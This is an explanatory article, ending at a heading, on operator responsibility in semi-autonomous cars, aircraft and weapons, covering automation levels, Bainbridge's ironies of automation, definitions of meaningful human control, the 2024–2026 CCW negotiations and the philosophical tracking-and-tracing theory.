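# Human-machine teaming and operator responsibility in semi-autonomous weapons, vehicles and aircraft

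## Semi-autonomous systems and the meanings of responsibility

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that performs part of a task itself while a person supervises it, approves what it does or stands by to take over. On a motorway, many cars now on sale can hold their speed, their distance from the vehicle in front and their place in the lane while the driver watches the road with hands near the wheel. Airliners on autopilot and some air-defence missile batteries also share work between machine and person. The operator is the person who supervises or uses the machine, such as a driver, pilot, test driver or missile crew member. When the machine does harm, the operator is usually the first person blamed.

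Suppose the car comes to roadworks where the lane markings are faint, and it drifts towards a motorcyclist in the next lane without sounding a warning. The driver, who has looked away for two seconds, grabs the wheel too late. Who is responsible for the motorcyclist's injuries depends on what "responsible" means and on what exactly the driver's job was. Many researchers want operators to have "meaningful human control", roughly enough real influence over a machine to answer for what it does, though they define the phrase in different ways.

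### Supervising a machine

Engineers call the driver's job supervisory control. A computer with its own sensors and motors runs a process for a while, within limits, while a person sets its goals, watches it, and occasionally corrects it or works the controls directly. Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the person's role into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. The driver on the motorway plans and programs only by choosing a destination and setting a speed. Nearly all the rest is monitoring, until something goes wrong and the driver has a second or two to diagnose it and intervene.

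A person and a computer share control when both act on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when one hands the task over to the other. Joost de Winter and his co-authors trace the distinction to a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built both arrangements into a driving simulator. In the shared version, driver and computer could both apply force to the steering wheel throughout. In the traded version, a twist above 0.2 newton metres, a light touch, gave the driver full authority, and the computer began to regain authority once the driver had stayed below that level for more than a second. A takeover is the operator's return to manual control, either at the machine's request or on the operator's own initiative.

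Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-step scale of how much of a decision the computer takes over. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides, acts and ignores the human. The middle of the scale is where most of the argument about operators happens. Take a missile crew with forty aircraft on its radar screen:

- At level 3 the computer narrows the choice to a few options. It marks three aircraft as possible threats, and the crew picks among them.
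- At level 4 it recommends one option, firing at a particular aircraft, and nothing happens unless the crew acts on the advice.
- At level 6 it gives the crew a limited time to object, perhaps ten seconds, and then fires.

If the crew is distracted and does nothing, a level 4 system holds fire and a level 6 system launches, even though their screens could look almost identical.

A single number for a machine's level of automation can describe only one of the many decisions it makes. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating the automation of four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A missile system might do all the gathering and analysis and leave the firing to the crew, who would decide freely but rely on information the computer had selected and interpreted. Rating automation on a scale can also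 mislead by making every increase in automation look like a loss of human control. Anti-lock brakes, for example, pulse faster than a driver could and let the driver keep steering while braking hard.

### The levels used for cars

The car industry has its own scale, on which the numbers have different meanings. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers, sorts driving features by who performs the driving task.

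| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drive, and watch the road throughout |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and step in whenever safety requires it |
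| 3, conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | Stay available, and drive when the system requests it |
| 4, high driving automation | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5, full driving automation | Does all the driving, in all conditions | Nothing while the system is on |

The "limited conditions" are a system's operational design domain: the roads, weather and speeds for which its engineers designed it.

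The car in the opening case has a level 2 feature. SAE International (2021), in a plain-language chart of the scale, describes the driver's duty at that level as "You must constantly supervise these support features", with steering and braking as needed. The driver is not guaranteed a warning. At level 3, the system monitors the driving and issues a request when the driver must take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car-industry association, notes that the driver must still take over in rare situations, such as a mechanical failure, even though the feature may not issue a request. If the driver fails to respond, the system may, for example, stop the car in its lane, according to the joint ISO and SAE edition of the *Taxonomy* (2021).

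The level 2 duty is the relevant one for most drivers. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says that level 3 technology is not widely available to buyers and that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* states that at level 2 the driver is "fully responsible" for driving.

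Two details of the standard matter for questions of blame. First, a level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can go from level 2 to level 0 when the driver presses a button. Second, the standard defines the role a person is expected to perform, even if they neglect it. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. The scale therefore defines whose job it was to watch, but not whether a person can do that job well for two hours. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, thinks level 2 safety depends on that ability. The supervisor has to be able to intervene effectively, which he calls "easier said than done".

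Writers on weapons more often speak of a loop. A weapon with a person "in the loop" fires only on a human command. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2013) uses "on the loop" for a weapon that can select targets and fire under the oversight of an operator who can stop it, and "out of the loop" for one that can do so without human input. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive has matching terms, except that its "autonomous weapon system" also covers supervised weapons. The harder disagreement is over weak supervision. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with an operator at the console, if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was in effect out of the loop.

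Researchers who study driving borrowed the phrase and often apply it to the person instead of the machine. A driver who has stopped following the road is out of the loop, even in a car that depends on the driver's supervision. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found that their field had no agreed definition of the term and proposed one.

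### Four senses of responsibility

In the case of the motorcyclist, the simplest sense of "responsible" is causal. The software steered the car out of the lane, the driver reacted late, and the worn paint at the roadworks contributed. A machine or a storm can be responsible in this sense.

Responsibility can also mean duty, and several people had duties here. The driver's level 2 role was to watch the road, engineers had to test the system on poorly marked roads, and a road authority had to maintain the markings. Liability concerns who must pay or face punishment under the law. A court could convict the driver of careless driving and still order the manufacturer to compensate the motorcyclist because its product was defective.

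Moral blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Most of us would blame a driver who had been typing a message for a minute, but blaming one who had glanced at a mirror seems harsh, although the duty was the same and the legal result might be too. If the company also knew about the fault with faint markings and advertised the car as able to drive itself, much of the blame moves to people at the company. George and colleagues note that some companies do market their products as capable of "autonomous driving" while relying on drivers to intervene, and Koopman sees a strong incentive for manufacturers to confuse the two.

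So the software can be the main cause of the harm, the driver can hold the duty, the manufacturer can owe compensation and its managers can deserve the blame. It may also be that nobody deserves the blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no one can fairly answer for it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in the 1960s, and he included capacity, the ability to understand what is required and act accordingly. Most disputes about operators are about whether they had this capacity. Assigning someone the duty to supervise in a manual or standard does not make them able to do it.

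### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that automation wears this ability away comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), whose *Ironies of Automation* is mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job, and automation takes away the daily practice that would keep operators good at them.

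In her account, an experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills, especially timing, fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the job then requires more skill than average from an operator who has less.

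Knowledge fades in the same way, and an operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which someone who must take over at once has no time to do.

Lisanne Bainbridge thought it was close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system effectively. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote in "Ironies of Automation" that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not help much, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators scrutinize a machine even less when it has worked well for a long time. Later researchers studied a related habit, automation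 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary information. If the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, it is also hard to see by what standard the operator could check its decisions.

She suggested time at the controls in every shift, practice in simulators, alarms, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also reasoned that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

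The paper argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own, and its operators were trained staff who worked shifts. Car drivers get no simulator practice and often have seconds to react where a plant operator has minutes, so the argument probably applies more strongly to them, but they still do plenty of ordinary driving, which should slow their loss of skill. Computers have improved enormously since 1983, but that alone does not seem to have solved the problem. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Case studies can establish that a problem persists, but not how common it is.

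### Supervisor or teammate

Some engineers hope to escape the ironies of automation by giving the person a more active part, and they describe the machine as a teammate. A supervisor has authority over the machine, sets its goal and checks its work, whereas teammates pursue a common goal, keep each other informed and adjust to one another, and either may act first. In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues set out what automation would need to be a "team player". Among other things, person and machine would have to be able to predict and redirect each other, a requirement that few drivers could say their lane-keeping system meets.

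Other researchers think the word implies qualities that machines lack. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them as team members. Another objection is that calling a machine a colleague may suggest that it carries a share of the blame that in fact falls on its operator, its maker or nobody. A machine can cause harm, but unlike a human teammate, it cannot owe a duty, stand trial or feel guilt.

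The disagreement about human-machine teams is partly about feelings and partly about facts. George and colleagues asked their drivers to rate, from 1 to 10, whether they and the automated vehicle had been working together towards the same goal. That is a sensible question about a design, but a high score would describe the driver's experience without showing whether the car was a partner in any sense that matters for blame. The phrase "human-machine team" is still useful if it means only an operator and a machine that share one task and can each act on it.

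Different kinds of research on these teams answer different questions. Philosophers and lawyers work out what "control" and "responsibility" ought to require, which no measurement can settle. Controlled experiments can show whether a design change alters what operators do, but they usually involve artificial tasks and small groups. George and colleagues, for example, tested 24 people aged 23 to 36, recruited around one university, and treat their results as preliminary. Road tests and interviews reveal how people use and understand these systems in ordinary traffic. Accident investigators can reconstruct how a machine, its design and its operator failed together in a particular accident, but they rarely see the moment-by-moment exchange between machine and operator, or the many similar situations that ended safely. Surveys, court cases and rules show whom people and institutions hold responsible,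 which may not be the person who deserves it.

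## Human control over weapons: Horowitz and Scharre's definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arms control. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, introduced it in a 2013 paper about UK government policy on autonomous weapons. The group wanted people to keep control over each individual attack, and it set three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

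Diplomats quickly adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". It was a major theme in May 2014, when the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute its success partly to its vagueness, which let governments with opposed positions use the same words. The phrase also let them move from arguing about what an autonomous weapon is to asking how much control people should keep.

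*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was the first detailed attempt to define "meaningful human control" for a policy audience. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist, and Paul Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons. They worried that without a definition the term would be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They read what advocates of human control had written and examined how armed forces already use weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Their work is conceptual, and they report no systematic sample of statements or weapons and no observations of crews.

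### What the advocates feared

Horowitz and Scharre found three concerns in the advocates' writing. The main one was accountability, specifically the fear of a responsibility gap. A weapon that obeys the laws of war when it works properly might malfunction and hit a target that nobody who built, tested or launched it had chosen.

Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how such a gap could arise in a criminal court. A conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge. The commander can say that the machine made a perceptual error no one could have expected, and the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each say they played a limited role. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this problem is solved if commanders deploy such weapons only where they can identify conditions that make the killing permissible, since a commander who ignores that limit is plainly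 responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander would have to know the battlefield well enough to judge whether those conditions hold. They borrow a test from Johannes Himmelreich: a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. An order to shell a known bunker easily meets this test, but an order to send a weapon to search for targets in a crowded city may not, because she cannot be confident that conditions in the city are what she believes them to be.

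Burri's answer works for reckless deployments. It helps less when a commander judged the situation reasonably and was wrong, although perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, as in many accidents with ordinary weapons.

The second concern was moral responsibility. Weighing expected civilian deaths against a military advantage is a moral judgement as well as a legal one, and some advocates think a person should make it even if a machine could reach lawful answers. The third was controllability. Armies generally do not want weapons they cannot control, but fear of falling behind a rival could push them to accept more risk, and a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it. Meeting one of these concerns does not meet the others, since engineers might make a weapon extremely reliable without anyone weighing the deaths it causes.

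Advocates also disagreed about what kind of rule they wanted. Some saw human control as a way to ensure that people can use a weapon in compliance with the existing laws of war, which are the same whether a soldier or a machine carries out the attack. Others held a view that Horowitz and Scharre call maximalist, which treats control as a separate requirement in addition to existing ones, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. An autonomous weapon that met all the existing requirements as well as good soldiers do, with nobody reviewing its targets, would be lawful on the first view but not on the second. Horowitz and Scharre took no side, but thought that any useful definition had to address all three concerns.

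### The button and the light bulb

They credit their clearest example to Peter Asaro, who advocates a ban. A person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. That person fires the weapon but does not have meaningful control over it. Someone who kills an enemy with a sword is at the opposite extreme.

Most modern weapons fall in between. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, knows about the target only through sensors and computers, and relies on another computer to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still think the pilot is in control because, unlike the person with the button, the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon, the target and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

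From cases like these they drew three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

The first two conditions rule out an operator who presses a button without making an informed decision. The third is needed because even a careful, well-informed operator may be using a weapon that behaves unpredictably. No single person needs to have all the information. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the lawyers, staff and commanders who selected it, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

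In the earlier example, a missile crew's computer recommends firing at a particular aircraft and waits for approval. An operator who checks the aircraft's height, speed and route before approving seems to meet the first two components. One who has approved the last twenty recommendations without looking is only pressing a button, even though the console and the log of approvals would look the same. An inspector therefore could not tell from a weapon's design alone whether its operators meet the definition, and would also need to know what they actually do and how much time they have to do it.

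### The case against "full" awareness

Horowitz and Scharre's main opponent was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers who want limits on military robots. Its May 2014 statement set three minimum standards. First, a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the area under attack and be able to react to any change since the planning stage. Second, the attack must involve active thought, with enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely side effects. Third, there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

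Horowitz and Scharre replied that hardly anyone has ever fought a war like that. Since at least the catapult, soldiers have used weapons without a perfect, live picture of the target area and without being able to recall a projectile after launch. Taken literally, the standard would outlaw weapons as old as the sling, and it would not clarify what is new about autonomy. They preferred Article 36's word "adequate", meaning enough information for a person to make an informed decision about whether the attack is lawful.

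Horowitz and Scharre are surely right about "full", which ICRAC could drop with little loss. Their objection to the abort requirement is less convincing, because a thrown rock lands within seconds, roughly where it was aimed, and very little can change on the way. But the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that Amoroso and Tamburrini describe, can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy, with no human action after launch. In that time the enemy might move a radar next to a school. The longer a weapon goes on choosing targets after the last human decision, the more important it is to be able to stop it, and that does seem to be something new about autonomy.

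### Can accepted practice set the standard?

Horowitz and Scharre held that a definition of human control would be impractical if it excluded weapons now in use without controversy, and that states would be unlikely to adopt it. This is a sensible prediction about diplomacy, but it has a serious flaw as a way to determine how much control people ought to have. If the definition is based on what accepted uses of weapons have in common, every accepted weapon will meet it, whether or not the practice was acceptable to begin with.

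CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), delivered a month after the paper, presented the three components as an account of how people control today's weapons and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. The components are useful as a description, but using them as a standard to judge present weapons is circular, because they describe how people already control those weapons.

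Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that landmines arguably fit the US definition of an autonomous weapon, since they strike without any further human decision. For decades armies treated mines as ordinary equipment, so anyone applying Horowitz and Scharre's method then would have needed a definition of human control that mines could satisfy. Most states later banned anti-personnel mines. Horowitz and Scharre could answer that their rule protects only uncontroversial weapons, and that mines had become controversial. But then campaigners, who wanted a standard to argue from, would have to win the argument about a weapon before the definition could count against it.

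Practice is also less settled than the method assumes. The British Brimstone missile could originally only search for targets by itself, inside an area the operator chose. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

Supervised air defence is the hardest case for Horowitz and Scharre. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count these as meaningfully controlled because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so that they can switch it off. In their view, such systems had existed for decades without raising significant questions. Yet in a footnote they cite the American Patriot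 air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, as a real example of the concern about accountability.

One possible way to reconcile the two is that crews normally control these systems, but the Patriot crews did not on those occasions because design or training fell short of the third component. This may be correct, but it needs evidence about crews, and Horowitz and Scharre offer only the general claim that trained operators clearly understand how their weapons will behave. Bainbridge's argument that people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Judging whether someone with a few seconds to object can make an informed, conscious decision requires evidence from experiments and accident reports.

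Whether a weapon meets the definition also depends on which decision a person has to control. If it is the decision to activate the system, supervised air defences pass easily, and many future weapons with no supervision might too. If it is the decision to make each engagement, some defences in use today could fail. Article 36 had taken a middle position by requiring control over each attack, which may include several targets. Horowitz and Scharre listed the question as unresolved, so their definition is much looser than its three components make it look.

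### Control that varies with the weapon

Heather Roff, an academic, and Richard Moyes, who worked for Article 36, stayed closer to the campaigners in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard. They wanted control before, during and after the use of a weapon, and over attacks at the tactical level as well as other levels of command. A general's approval of a campaign would therefore not be enough, which fills part of the gap that Horowitz and Scharre left. However, terms such as "timely" still need numerical limits, and these must differ between an incoming rocket and a parked truck.

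Amoroso and Tamburrini abandoned a single formula for that reason. They started from three things a human controller must always do: prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, remain someone a court could hold criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. How much control this requires depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They slightly adapted the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale, which runs from most human control to least.

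| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack | For targets planned in advance, or for human targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
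| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Only for defence against objects, such as incoming shells |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not at all, unless limits on time and area are so tight that the choice of target is really the operator's |

L3 and L4 would be lawful only where states had agreed on a specific exception. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms are harder to predict, which would push them back towards L1 and L2.

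Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme gives grounds for criticising present practice that Horowitz and Scharre's does not. The Harpy's long unsupervised search fails its requirements, as does Brimstone's original mode, though Amoroso and Tamburrini call the missile a borderline case. They accept supervised defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, but warn that automation bias gets worse when a person's only role is to override the machine's decisions. Even their narrow L4 exception relies on the machine telling objects from people, and a system built to shoot down missiles may mistake a crewed aircraft for one. The scheme also faces political difficulty because every exception needs international agreement, and states with advanced weapons have little reason to accept a treaty that forbids whatever it does not explicitly allow.

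Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) for "meaningful human certification" rather than more human control. People under stress, with poor information and little time, make bad targeting decisions, so adding a person at the last moment may make an attack less accurate. She proposed that people decide on the use of force at the strategic level and certify, through rigorous testing, that the weapon performs its task better than a person would.

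Cummings takes the weakness of operators more seriously than Horowitz and Scharre did, and her case on controllability is strong. Certification does less to address the other two concerns. If a certified weapon kills the wrong people, the official who signed the certificate can say that it passed every test and that no test covers every battlefield. An enemy will also look for situations the testers missed. Good test results will not satisfy people who think a human should make each decision to kill.

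### The rules in late 2026

Since 2024 a group of government experts under the CCW, the GGE on LAWS (short for "lethal autonomous weapons systems"), had been negotiating a draft under a Dutch chair. The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to ensure it by measures such as these:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
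- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself

Much of this elaborates on Horowitz and Scharre's third component. It also includes ICRAC's demand for a way to abort an attack, but in a weaker form, because "and/or" would let a state fit a self-destruct timer instead.

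The July 2024 draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36 supported this as a guard against loopholes. The December 2025 version omits that wording and covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator". A state could argue that an operator who presses a button to approve every target without looking is intervening, and that the text therefore does not apply to the weapon.

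The old disagreement also continued over what kind of rule this is. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1* notes that the chair moved the phrase about human judgement and control from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to these weapons. This looks like a small gain for the maximalists. But on 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its report by consensus, Turkey's delegate said that references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript.

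That word order may matter. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control". The chair also said "control and human judgment" when he presented the adopted report the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. At the same session, Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

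Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January to the removal of a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable and explainable to the people responsible for it. A similar requirement was back in the draft by the summer, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC supported that draft as a basis for a treaty but criticised it for not prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can stop being military targets before a strike, as a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by then.

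The CCW's review conference in November 2026 did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the CCW works by consensus and that the United States and Russia were among the states opposed, although campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

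US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". It requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording dates from 2012, and the department kept it when it reissued the directive in January 2023. "Judgment" is a looser word than "control", since a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon and have no influence over it afterwards. The word "appropriate" allows the required level to vary, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend, but the department decides for itself what is appropriate. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing, training and understandable controls, and senior officials must review many autonomous designs before development and again before use. Amoroso and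 Tamburrini thought the 2012 version would bring states much closer to meaningful control if they copied it, and that its main flaw was that high-ranking officials could override it.

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has since tested who gets to set such limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law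 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), while a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood as of mid-November.

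## The philosophical theory of meaningful human control

Arms control definitions of meaningful human control list what an operator should have, such as adequate information and time to act, but they do not explain why having those things makes a person responsible for what a weapon does. A group of philosophers and engineers, most of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, has tried to explain this with a theory meant for cars as much as for weapons. The theory began as a response to the argument that nobody is responsible for what some machines do.

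### The argument for a responsibility gap

We normally hold the maker or the operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this becomes unfair when the machine goes on learning while people use it:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they are able to predict and control it.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict, even in principle, what it will do.
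3. So it is not fair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society would face harms that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not assign to anyone. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war but concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He asked who would be responsible if such a weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime, and he rejected the designers, the commanding officer and the machine itself as answers. He objected to the weapons on these grounds because he held that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

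A common reply is that someone can be responsible for an act without having predicted that particular act. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open cannot know whom it will attack, but she is plainly to blame. Susanne Burri argues that a reckless commander is likewise to blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible for what.

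This reply is weaker when the knowledge and the duty belong to different people. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will decide sensibly when to use it. The commanders know that the decision is theirs, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Often each side will have been careless not to ask the other, but if neither had reason to ask, it is hard to say who deserves the blame. The weapon need not be able to learn for this to happen, so the problem also arises for ordinary semi-autonomous systems.

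Blame is also only part of what people want from those in charge of a machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence*, distinguish four gaps. In the case of the car that drifted into a motorcyclist at some roadworks, they would be:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the injury.
- **Moral accountability:** the driver and the engineers cannot understand what the car did well enough to explain it to the motorcyclist.
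- **Public accountability:** the officials who allowed the car on the road cannot explain its behaviour to a court or a parliament.
- **Active responsibility:** people are unable to meet their obligations in the first place, as when a driver's duty to watch the road is more than a person can keep up.

Closing one gap may leave the others open. Software that explained its decisions would help the engineers give an account of the crash, but it would not have given the driver more time to react. Even if the critics of Matthias and Sparrow are right that someone is always to blame, this does little to solve the problem if that person could never have done the job.

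### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to describe the kind of control that would prevent such gaps. They took their main idea from the debate about free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes, as long as the causes are the right kind. According to the compatibilists John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons and be the person's own.

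An agoraphobic man sees from his window that someone in the street needs help. He knows he ought to go out, but his phobia makes this extremely difficult. He is not fully responsible for staying inside, because the process that produces his behaviour hardly responds to a reason he himself accepts. A brainwashed person fails the other test, because although the process may respond to reasons, they are someone else's.

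Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's move is to let this process extend outside the head. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone's sensors and software are part of how the commander's decisions turn into actions, so they must pass similar tests. That gives two conditions, both of them necessary:

- **Tracking.** The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate the person from the effects.
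- **Tracing.** Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have, and (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

This sense of "responsive" is adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on software to detect whether children are near a target. The software tracks the facts when it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were not. The weapon must also change its behaviour when the facts change her reasons, for example by holding fire.

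A good record does not prove that a system meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car that has driven safely for a million kilometres on well-marked roads may fail where the markings are faint.

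Tracing takes its name from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. With complex machines, responsibility often traces back to other people. A pilot should check before take-off that her aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do, but she has to rely on engineers and inspectors for most of that check. If one of them failed to do their part, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

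The tracing condition requires one person to both understand the machine and accept responsibility for it. In the earlier weapon example, the programmers understood the machine and the commanders accepted responsibility, but nobody did both. The same can happen with a level 2 car when the company knows the car's limits and uses the terms and conditions to shift responsibility to a driver who overestimates the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raised this concern about a fatal 2016 Tesla crash.

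The phrase "in a position to understand" is loose enough that a carmaker could argue the owner's manual put every driver in that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want more than this, since they ask for research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part, and for training and licensing where they are not. They likewise argue against the suggestion that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to keep an autonomous weapon under control. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using one, including whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether the staff could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Requiring a general to assess all this does not make the general able to do so. But the theory does not specify how much understanding is enough.

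Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander may use a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful control, and the commander is guilty because of that control.

### Why the usual idea of control asks too little

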